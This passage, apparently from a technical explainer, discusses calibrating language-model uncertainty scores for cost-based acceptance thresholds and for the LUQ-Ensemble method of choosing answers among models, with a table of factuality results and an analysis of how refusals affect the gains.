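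Some developers want to minimize cost rather than meet a fixed error rate. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, accepting an item is worthwhile when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten, so the threshold is 0.90. This threshold is reliable only if the scores are calibrated. With Laya's raw scores in Portuguese and a 0.90 threshold, the cost was equivalent to 0.99 reviews per request, about the same as having a person check everything. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.79.

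#### Choosing among models

For each question, LUQ-Ensemble keeps the answer from whichever of several models has the lowest LUQ uncertainty. Like the three-model system in the previous section, it can favour a less factual model whose confidence scores are generally higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested four combinations of three models. The scores below count a refusal as zero.

| Models | Factuality of the best one alone | LUQ-Ensemble |
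|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna-33B | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Yi-34B-Chat, Tulu-2-70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna-33B | 67.3% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Yi-34B-Chat | 72.1% | 76.6% |

The gains in the first two rows are good evidence that LUQ's scores were comparable enough to help, since those models rarely refused. In the third row, GPT-3.5 supplied 92% of the answers and the other two models added almost nothing. The gain in the last row may have little to do with comparing confidence. GPT-4 refused about a tenth of the questions, and the ensemble could replace each refusal with another model's answer. If those replacements were 45% factual, they alone would account for the whole gain of about 4.5 points. Scoring the ensemble only on questions that all three models answered would show whether comparing confidence contributed to the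 gain.

The choice of score also matters. With a different measure of agreement, the first combination fell to 43.3%, below Tulu-2-70B alone. A developer can make the scores more comparable by fitting a separate Platt function for each model, using labels from the same source. The chosen answers then need a separate calibration test, because a model's scores can be right on average across all its answers but too high for the ones chosen.
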